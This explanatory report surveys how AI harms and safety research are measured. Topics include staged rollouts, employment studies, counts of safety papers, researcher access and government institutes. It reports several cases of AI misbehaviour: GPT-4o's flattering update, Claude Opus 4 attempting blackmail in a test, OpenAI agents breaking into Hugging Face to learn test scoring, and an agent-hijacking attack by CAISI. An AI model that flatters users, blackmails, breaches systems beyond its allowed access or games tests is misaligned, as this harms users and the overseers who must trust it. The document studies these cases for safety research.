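Other results may hold for longer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text describes poorly. Recording each step should also work for later models, and can show progress even when almost nobody finishes. A team that kept its laboratory, tasks and scoring ready could repeat the trial with each generation of models, though such studies are expensive.

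### Gradual rollout as an experiment

A staged release can also be an experiment if the company chooses the early users at random. It might give a new chatbot to a random 5% of customers in the first month, another 20% in the third and everyone else in the sixth. Those still waiting serve as a comparison group. If distress rises equally in both groups, because of exams or bad news, the company has no reason to blame the chatbot. If it rises only among those who have the chatbot, the company can stop before the next stage.

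Most staged releases don't assign early access at random. When OpenAI gave its dots agents to Pro subscribers first, price determined who got them. People who pay for an expensive plan may differ from later users in age, work and experience with AI, so comparing the two groups could confuse the effects of the agents with the effects of those differences. The same problem arises when people volunteer for early access.

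The groups also need to be large. Suppose a serious reaction affects 1 user in 10,000 each month, and the new version doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level, the company would need about 235,000 people in each group for a month. A large chatbot company has that many users, but a laboratory trial could never recruit them. The company would still have to decide beforehand what to count and which result would stop the rollout.

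A random rollout can mislead when people outside the test group feel the effects. If half the pupils in a class have an AI tutor, their teacher may change the lessons for everyone, and the comparison will understate what the tutor did. The company could choose whole schools at random, but it would need many of them. A random rollout would also miss effects that take longer than six months to appear, since by then nobody is still waiting for the tutor.

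### Population statistics and young workers' jobs

Researchers study slow effects on a whole society using records collected for other reasons, such as payrolls, surveys and hospital admissions. They group people or occupations by exposure to AI and compare how the groups change. The comparison is unreliable if something else affected the same groups at the same time, as the dispute over young workers shows.

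Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, taking November 2022 as 100). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses. The decline among young workers came mostly from firms hiring fewer of them, and departures did not increase.

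Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, propose a different cause. Working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and may slow their learning, so firms have less reason to hire them. Remote work also spread through much the same occupations as AI. Exposure to remote work and exposure to AI have a rank correlation of 0.77 across occupations (1 would mean identical rankings), with software developers near the top of both lists and electricians near the bottom.

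The data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When the researchers included both, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also shifted later hiring towards experienced people. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the fall in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, which fits the remote work explanation.

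Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this objection with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. The table gives the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for workers aged 22 to 25, adjusted for other differences between occupations. The intervals follow from the study's standard errors.

| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
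|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 | 11 to 25 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | −1 to 20 |
| Remote work, degrees and interest rates | 8.0 | −3 to 19 |

Remote work alone explains little of this gap, but education explains about half. Graduates' jobs may have suffered for some reason other than AI. AI may also be the cause, if it replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. With all the controls included, the data are consistent with no gap and with one as large as the original.

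The two studies also measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people employed at a sample of American firms that overrepresents large employers and exposed occupations, and they find a smaller gap in national surveys. Lambert and Schindler use job advertisements to measure the balance between junior and senior hiring, which would stay the same if firms cut both by the same proportion. They say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on jobs. Job advertisements may also have become a less reliable measure of hiring, since AI makes it easier for employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

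*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026 compared with previous summers. Their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so comparing June with March would have produced a false alarm. Reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;* gives the 2026 figure as 7.3%, above the previous summer but within the normal range. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one raised the rate, but there was still no significant increase over previous summers.

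This is compatible with a gap in exposed occupations, because a graduate who hoped to write software but works in a shop counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu's findings are useful against the claim that AI has already put large numbers of graduates out of work, but much less useful for finding out whether AI has changed which jobs they get.

A long data series helps to separate these explanations. Records from 2018 onwards show that exposed and less exposed occupations had already moved apart during the pandemic and had returned to roughly their old relation by November 2022, which a series beginning in 2021 would have hidden. In later years the gap kept widening well after interest rates had peaked, which makes high rates a less likely cause. If remote work has stopped spreading, its effect should eventually level off, while any effect of AI should grow with use.

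Measuring a trend requires using the same method throughout. Earlier versions of the payroll study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%, using a calculation that adjusted for changes at individual firms. Comparing those figures with the current 19%, which is calculated differently, would exaggerate the trend. By the current measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

Some labour markets react sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online freelancing platform which found that writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' contracts are short, so a client can stop buying at once. A firm with permanent staff may instead not replace the next person who leaves, which takes years to show up in the figures.

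### How a finding changes a product, a safeguard or a rule

A company that finds a harm after release can withdraw or change the product, add a safeguard such as a filter, or require later versions to pass a new test. Governments can change rules, but they need to know how long a finding will hold. A regulator that relied on the biology trial could set a date for repeating it, or require a new trial when a model does much better on laboratory questions. Hong and colleagues argue for this kind of adaptive policy.

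An update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o more flattering, and users soon posted conversations in which it praised foolish or dangerous plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and restored an earlier version.

In its May 2025 account of the episode, OpenAI wrote that its standard tests had looked good and that the few users who tried the update before release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on release specifically checked for flattery. The trial had measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, which it thought had probably weakened its existing protection against flattery.

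OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process and treat such behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when other measures looked good. Users found this fault within days because they could recognise it in a single conversation and post the evidence.

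## What researchers publish on, measured by counting papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that five leading AI companies published the equivalent of about six papers mentioning flattery, persuasion, addictive design or reward hacking in their titles or abstracts between January 2020 and March 2025. OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o the following month. Counting papers is the most direct way to see whether researchers study the problems that agendas list, but the results depend heavily on which papers the counters collect and what they call safety.

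### How a count works

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) collected the main-track papers of ten conferences from 2020 to 2025: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on the ethics of AI. Of the 69,290 papers with usable abstracts, only 2.5% came from the ethics conferences. The collection leaves out journals, preprints, workshops and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Leaving out the benchmark tracks probably lowers the count of safety evaluations, since researchers often publish a new test as a benchmark.

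Anyone counting safety papers needs a definition of safety, and no standard one exists. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, notes that the field has no authoritative journal and that the leading research repositories have no single category for it. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition modelled on frontier developers' risk policies. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They class research on harm to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, as ethics, and most work on making narrower models robust or explainable as reliability. ETO uses a very broad definition, and its clusters of safety papers in *The state of global AI safety research* include algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

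Researchers usually use a language model to sort papers by topic. Keywords alone work badly because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images and "bias" has a statistical meaning. Silva and Oduro had a model read every title and abstract and keep anything that might be about safety or ethics, which left 8,374 candidates. A second, more detailed reading removed papers that mentioned these topics only in passing, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

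To check these labels, Silva and Oduro gave a sample of papers to a model from a different developer. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in the first reading 98% of the time, but on whether to confirm it in the second only 85% of the time. Most candidates pass the second reading, so two models would often agree on it by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement on the second reading was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the two researchers then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed, and sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. Reading only the disagreements can't catch papers that both models misread in the same way. Strauss and colleagues also used language models to classify papers, but describe no human check of the results.

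The definition probably matters more than the classifier's errors. Roytburg and Miller had sorted papers from many of the same conferences, using a wider definition of safety that includes robustness and explainability. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, but Silva and Oduro's classifier put 27% of these under safety, 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. The two classifications agreed on 81% of ethics papers.

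| Count | Papers covered | What counts as safety | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Very broad, including fairness | About 2% |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Narrow, about highly capable systems | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety and ethics together | 6.3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, including bias and privacy | 12.5% |

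ETO reports the smallest share despite using one of the widest definitions, because it divides by all AI research, including applied work in fields such as medicine. Strauss and colleagues report the largest share, partly because they looked only at generative AI papers from eleven prominent institutions. Depending on which figure is chosen, the table can support a claim that safety research is neglected or that it is flourishing.

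### How fast safety research has grown

By Silva and Oduro's definition, the ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. The conferences nearly tripled in size over that period, so safety's share of papers rose less steeply, from 0.5% to 6.4%. In 2025 it passed the share of ethics papers, which was 6.0%. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. The candidate papers from the first reading followed almost the same curve as the confirmed papers, so loose screening doesn't explain the trend.

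ETO finds much less change. It put safety at 2% of AI research for 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* put the share at about 2% for 2018 to 2023. Safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, but AI research as a whole also grew quickly. Both results can be right if work on highly capable models expanded fast at the leading conferences while older subjects, such as fairness and robustness, grew at about the same pace as the rest of AI.

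By a rough estimate from ETO's newer data, a little under 3% of AI articles from 2019 to 2024 were about safety. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the world total, so the total is about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, roughly 10% of all AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. The earlier estimate was 2%, but part of the rise may come from improvements ETO has since made to its database. ETO's figures leave out articles published only in Chinese. This omission may matter more each year, since Chinese organisations' output of safety articles in English grew by 365% from 2019 to 2024, while American output grew by 66%.

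### What the safety papers study

In 2020, 55.9% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection dealt with interpretability and understanding, which is mostly research into how models work internally. By 2025 this share had fallen to 32.5%, while the share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling had risen from 18% to 60%. These categories mainly cover attacks on language models, safeguards against attacks, and alignment training. Silva and Oduro link the change to the spread of chat models, which researchers could attack and companies had reason to defend.

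The size of the shift is uncertain because there were only 34 safety papers in 2020, and moving three of them to another heading would change a share by 9 percentage points. A subject's share can also fall even as researchers publish more on it. The number of papers on interpretability and understanding rose from 19 to more than 400. Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch of the field, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%, although the number of papers went from 6 to about 8.

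Few of the papers deal directly with the dangers that the narrow definition emphasises. Of the 2,182 papers, 28 (1.3%) were mainly about tests of dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, biological risk, or control, which here means keeping a system safe even if it works against its overseers. Experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues had ranked tests for deception and for biological and other weapons near the top. Part of the shortage arises because Silva and Oduro looked at machine-learning conferences, where a laboratory trial with novices is unlikely to appear, and because developers report many tests of dangerous abilities in system cards. But interpretability researchers also publish much of their work outside conferences, and the collection still included 761 of their papers.

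Safety papers also rely heavily on evidence that a computer can produce without any users. About 94% use automated metrics, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses, while about 1% study people and 0.8% draw on a system in use. The 94% is weak evidence of this reliance by itself, because a paper can use several kinds of evidence and 69% of ethics papers also use automated metrics. The low shares for people and deployed systems are stronger evidence, since ethics papers study people about ten times as often (10.5%) and deployed systems six times as often (4.8%), though both are uncommon there too.

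### Company papers and harm after release

Strauss and colleagues compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. From 9,439 papers on generative AI, they selected 1,178 on safety and reliability and had a language model put each into one of eight categories:

- testing and evaluation;
- alignment;
- risks after deployment, including addictive or persuasive behaviour;
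- ethics and bias;
- safety of agents;
- interpretability and transparency;
- policy and governance;
- privacy and security.

The study divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations. This avoids counting a joint paper several times, but it gives a minor contributor as much credit as the person who led the work. Dividing credit reduced the companies' count from 383 safety papers to 255, and the universities' from 795 to 438.

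The companies' papers were increasingly concentrated in alignment and testing. Few dealt with policy or with risks after deployment, and research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. This pattern is partly a result of assigning each paper to only one category. Several papers on flattery and persuasion, for example, were counted under alignment and other headings, although users encounter these problems after release. Some testing also happens after release, but when Strauss and colleagues had two AI models review the testing papers, the models classified only 15% to 35% as dealing substantively with systems in use. The proportions were similar for companies and universities.

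Strauss and colleagues therefore also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords in eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These areas accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Both percentages look small partly because most generative AI papers aren't about safety. The companies published 67 papers in these areas, equal to 26% of the number of their safety papers, although many of the 67 don't count as safety papers under the study's definition.

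Companies published about 9 papers on medical settings and 8 on misinformation, while the universities published 53 on each. On accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, the companies published 24 papers and the universities 28, even though the universities published more than twice as many papers overall. Paying customers notice inaccuracy. Neither group's papers on behaviour covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

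However, the keywords were narrow. The medical search looked for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would miss a paper on patients that used none of those words. A doctor who finds that a model gives dangerous advice may also publish in a medical journal without calling the subject AI safety. Strauss and colleagues would count that paper only if it matched their search terms for generative AI and had an author at one of the eleven institutions. The nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine that ETO counts probably include some research like this, although many will be about using AI rather than the harm it does.

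The data also end in March 2025, so they exclude Hsu and Arnesen's 2026 comparison of OpenAI's models in tests and in real use, which is the kind of company research that Strauss and colleagues found missing. A few such studies would barely change the percentages, but they could be more useful than many papers that test a model only in a laboratory.

### Whose harms count as safety

Silva and Oduro asked whose injuries the AI safety field counts as safety problems. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought took the white, middle-class man as its model of a human being and defined Black people as his opposite, which helped to justify slavery and colonialism. They reason that if AI safety has inherited this model, it will treat a threat to everyone as a catastrophe and documented harm to Black people as "bias". They also point out that most frontier developers'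 risk policies set thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks but none for racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

Silva and Oduro quote a common reply from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, that extinction would make every other issue irrelevant. They answer that anti-Black racism has itself been catastrophic, so severity can't explain where the field draws the line. This doesn't fully answer Tegmark's point, which is about an outcome that nobody survives. But his point doesn't establish how likely extinction is, or why a company that prepares for it couldn't also set a threshold for discrimination.

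Silva and Oduro's best-known contrast is that 11% of safety papers mention harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The definitions produce part of this gap. A paper counts as ethics because it concerns harm to people and groups, so a high figure for ethics papers is almost guaranteed. Catastrophic risk and general references to "harmful content" don't count as harm to people, so a paper on stopping a model from helping to build a biological weapon could be among the 89% of safety papers that mention no such harm. They also report that 37% of safety papers describe no harm of any kind, so up to 63% describe some harm.

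They also place research on social bias in language models under ethics, unless a paper treats it mainly as a problem of frontier safety. If all 690 of their ethics papers on stereotypes and social bias moved to safety, and every one of them mentioned harm to people, the safety figure would rise from 11% to 33% and the ethics figure would fall from 78% to 73%. Even this adjustment, which overcorrects because some of the 690 don't concern language models, would leave a large gap.

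The results on race have the same problem. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities, but these numbers are low partly because bias research is counted as ethics. Silva and Oduro therefore examined the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, and found only three that describe racial harm in safety terms. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it's hard to write about racial harm without words such as "bias" and "fairness", which are typical of ethics papers.

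Where the papers appear depends less on these labels. The three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers focused on race, although they supplied only 2.5% of the collection. The four machine-learning conferences, which supplied 76.5%, published only 30 such papers.

Some of these papers concern safety measures themselves. Researchers found that hate-speech classifiers, alignment training and methods for removing toxic language can harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English, and they published the results as ethics research. A company that judged its filter only by how much abuse it blocked would miss this harm. Silva and Oduro also found 91 safety papers on evaluating harm and trustworthiness, none of which made race a substantial topic. That category explicitly includes biased outputs, so the definition does not explain the omission here.

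Silva and Oduro's figures show that safety research neglects racial harm, but they don't explain why. Safety researchers may consider it unimportant, or they may leave it to colleagues who know the subject better. The conference papers don't suggest that work on catastrophe has crowded out work on race, since only 28 safety papers were mainly about the dangers that the field's policies emphasise. Race also accounts for only 5% to 7% of ethics papers each year. Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts, so their count leaves out papers that discuss race only in the main text.

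If officials take their idea of safety from developers' policies, however, a model could pass every required test while treating Black users worse, and the reason for the neglect would matter little to those users. Silva and Oduro also see a risk that safety researchers, in trying to fix this, might absorb work on race and keep only the parts that fit their existing methods.

### Who writes papers with whom

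Safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own field. The separation would matter less if they often worked together. Roytburg and Miller took 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, classified authors by the terms in their titles and abstracts, and linked co-authors. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would put about half of collaborations within a group.

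Safety and ethics research are divided, but some of the figures overstate the division. Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics, and concluded that contact depends on a handful of people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from the network itself, in which a few people write with many others.

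They also measured what share of pairs of researchers were connected by at most five links of co-authorship. The share was 16.9% for pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. It was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers at these conferences are therefore less connected to one another than to safety researchers, which suggests several separate groups more than a single camp. Co-authorship misses people who read and use each other's work without writing together.

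Roytburg and Miller propose bringing the fields closer through tests that combine the concerns of each, for example by requiring a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat different groups fairly. This kind of test could catch a filter that blocks dangerous requests but also penalises African American English.

### What the counts leave out

A fall in published papers can mean that a company has become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite reports that it may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Secrecy can also make safety look like a larger part of a company's work than it is, because leading laboratories rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, as a commenter on the forum post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* points out. Safety accounts for about 16%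 of the generative AI papers from the five companies Strauss and colleagues studied, but readers can infer little from that figure about how the companies divide their staff or computers.

Most counts also give every paper equal weight, whether it reports an eight-week laboratory trial or describes another way to jailbreak a chatbot. Counting citations gives more weight to papers that other researchers use. ETO finds that safety articles average 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. But citations measure attention more than quality, and one gap in the data can change the result. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 17,709 citations, but note that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper that has about 13,000 more.

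These totals also don't measure whether a finding changed what a company did. Strauss and colleagues exclude system cards, so their count would leave out OpenAI's unfavourable findings about GPT-6.2 Astra. It would also leave out the objections OpenAI's own researchers raised before the halt to GPT-6.1 Astra, unless somebody wrote them up as a paper.

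## Who does the research and what each can examine

The developer of a frontier model usually decides who can examine what, which partly explains what researchers publish. A company's own scientists can examine the training data and records of how customers use the product, while a university team may have access only to the public chatbot. Hsu and Arnesen, for example, could compare tests with real use because they had OpenAI's records.

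### Four kinds of institution

| Institution | What it can examine | What it may publish | Who can stop the work | Questions it tends to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company laboratory | Its own models at every stage, training data, usage records | Whatever its managers and lawyers clear | The company's management | Is the next model safe enough to use or sell? |
| Government institute | Public models, and unreleased ones that companies share or a law opens | Its conclusions, without trade or state secrets | Ministers, or a company that withdraws voluntary access | Could this model help with weapons, cyberattacks or crime? |
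| University | Public models and published weights | Almost anything it finds | Funders, ethics committees, or a company that closes an account | How do models work, and whom do they harm? |
| Independent nonprofit | Public models, and whatever a company agrees to show | Whatever its agreement with the company allows | Donors, or the company that gave access | Are the company's claims about its model true? |

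Company researchers can examine more than anyone else, but they have the least freedom to describe what they find. Their managers can end a project or hold back a paper, though they may not often use that power to choose subjects. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." It also notes that OpenAI's system cards now contain much of the company's public safety work, which ties that work to the release of particular models. A report due at launch is poorly suited to a question that takes three years to answer, such as how daily chatbot use affects teenagers.

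University researchers can usually publish what they like, and their careers depend on publishing, but they have limited access to the systems. They can examine the internals of a model with published weights, but such models are several months behind the best closed ones. To study a closed model, they depend on an account that the company can suspend if an experiment looks like misuse. O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidised access to frontier models, for example through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing resources with researchers. A subsidy would let a poorly funded team run more prompts, but wouldn't by itself give it access to the training data or usage records.

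An independent nonprofit can get more access to a company's models by agreement with the company. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions of its o3 model to the American and British institutes and to outside evaluators including METR and Apollo Research. METR's *Featured Research* lists several such partnerships and states that METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it free use of their models.

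The agreement also shapes what evaluators ask. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator who keeps to that definition may never examine a subject about which the company has made no claims.

### Five levels of access

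The first level is public use, where anyone can send a model prompts and read the answers. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model had tried to blackmail a fictional user in a test. In *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That*, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, describes similar tests it ran before Anthropic had published its method. Its results were notably different from Anthropic's. Opus 4 recognised the scenario as a test, so the testers changed the names and added ordinary office emails until the model's reasoning no longer mentioned a test.

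Scale's tests used only text, while Anthropic's agent operated a computer desktop. In Anthropic's scenario, the agent also learned that every alternative to blackmail had failed or was impossible. Outsiders with an ordinary account could therefore discover that the behaviour depended on details of the set-up. They couldn't tell whether the two other models they tested had also recognised the scenario, because those models' reasoning was hidden.

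Some developers give evaluators a version of the model with the safeguards off. METR (2026) received such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, along with the model's raw chain of thought, for its June evaluation of the model on software tasks. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

Researchers can learn things by modifying a model that they can't learn by prompting it. A model that won't explain how to culture a virus may lack the knowledge, or may only have learned to refuse. In a study of "model tampering" listed by Arb Research, Che and colleagues altered models' weights and internal signals to see whether suppressed abilities would return. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are published. For a closed model, a researcher needs the weights or a service through which the company retrains the model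 on request.

Internal records show how a company uses and monitors its models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company shared its most capable internal models and non-public information on how its staff used AI, how it monitored that use and how fast the models were improving. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, regardless of when models are released. This schedule suits the study of internal deployment because such deployment may have no launch date. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

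Outsiders with access like an employee's can follow a question through code, documents and conversations. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers could examine internal code and documentation and question some technical staff, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI-issued devices that stayed there. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they had done so in some earlier evaluations. Scale's testers had far less access but hadn't needed anyone's permission to publish.

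### What government institutes may do

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also announced a criminal misuse team that the institute would run jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

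When the institute was renamed, the harms it focused on changed more than its technical work did. It continued to test frontier models before release, study safeguards and support alignment research, and it treats loss of control as a security matter. Equality and data protection regulators remained responsible for discrimination, and they deal mostly with systems already in use.

The institute also moved closer to the intelligence services. In October 2025, Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that the institute's new interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been head of AI at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Such ties can give the institute knowledge of weapons and attackers that a university can't obtain, but they make it harder to publish the reasoning behind a result. The institute has no legal power to demand a model and relies on agreements with developers.

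The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI would give the US government's AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing and joint research. Its new mandate was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems, including any backdoors in them.

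OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff used early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how it was built, and later attacked the released product. They found two new vulnerabilities that at first looked useless to an attacker. By combining these with a method of hijacking the agent, they could take control of the computer it was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had signed in. The attack worked about half the time. These security specialists could find it because they tested the whole product, including the software around the model.

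CAISI's position depends on the government in power. A minister can rename an institute and change its priorities if it has no statute of its own, as happened to CAISI in June 2025. That October, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* urged Congress to authorise CAISI formally.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can examine a model without the developer's invitation. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The office can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the company has complied, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.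 Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are for enforcing the Act, so the office starts by asking whether a company has met its duties. They also apply to models on the European market. They may not cover a model that a company uses only for internal research, although outsiders know least about such models.

In 2024, Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its national AI safety institute. Its mandate is to research testing, safer model design, content verification, and governance, and it has no enforcement powers over developers. A small country can still contribute tests that larger ones neglect. The institute has worked with its counterparts abroad to test how models behave in different languages, since testing mainly in English would miss behavior that appears in other languages.

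### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine its records of the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) are unusually open about what they received. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood. They had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August.

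The investigators saw more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, although they could ask for more data. Researchers with good records may therefore still be unable to query the model they are studying, as an ordinary customer can with a public model.

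The agreed scope of the August investigation was narrow. It left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* sets out what METR thinks an investigation should cover, including tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's countermeasures deal with the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry can supply basic facts sooner.

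For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion, so the sample couldn't show how many agents communicated without joining the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had used the main communication channel.

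To check the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the messages. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on that channel. Even if they had found all 100 messages, about 3% of the larger set could still have been missing from the transcripts, by the rule used earlier for clean test runs.

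Nobody could have read all the transcripts. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Even if the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens each, three people reading full time would have needed more than ten years, and many transcripts were several times longer. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the agents in the incident had been copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues say that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that they can't rule out that it misled them.

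OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. In exchange, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions without acknowledgement in the text. They wrote that it had not.

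OpenAI had already made several key facts public at a security conference about a week after the investigators started, according to *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of them on Planned Obsolescence. The investigators' report added an outside estimate that about 700 of some 1,200 communicating agents took part in the attack. The investigators also judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, more than to steal the answers. They explained how much evidence was missing and why, which may be the most useful part of the report for other researchers.

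The investigators didn't see OpenAI's own report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI had drawn partly on their work, and both sides used OpenAI's data, so agreement between the reports isn't independent confirmation.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator could watch a company make a decision, whereas an investigation after an incident begins with records kept by others. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Anthropic's version as letting evaluators observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

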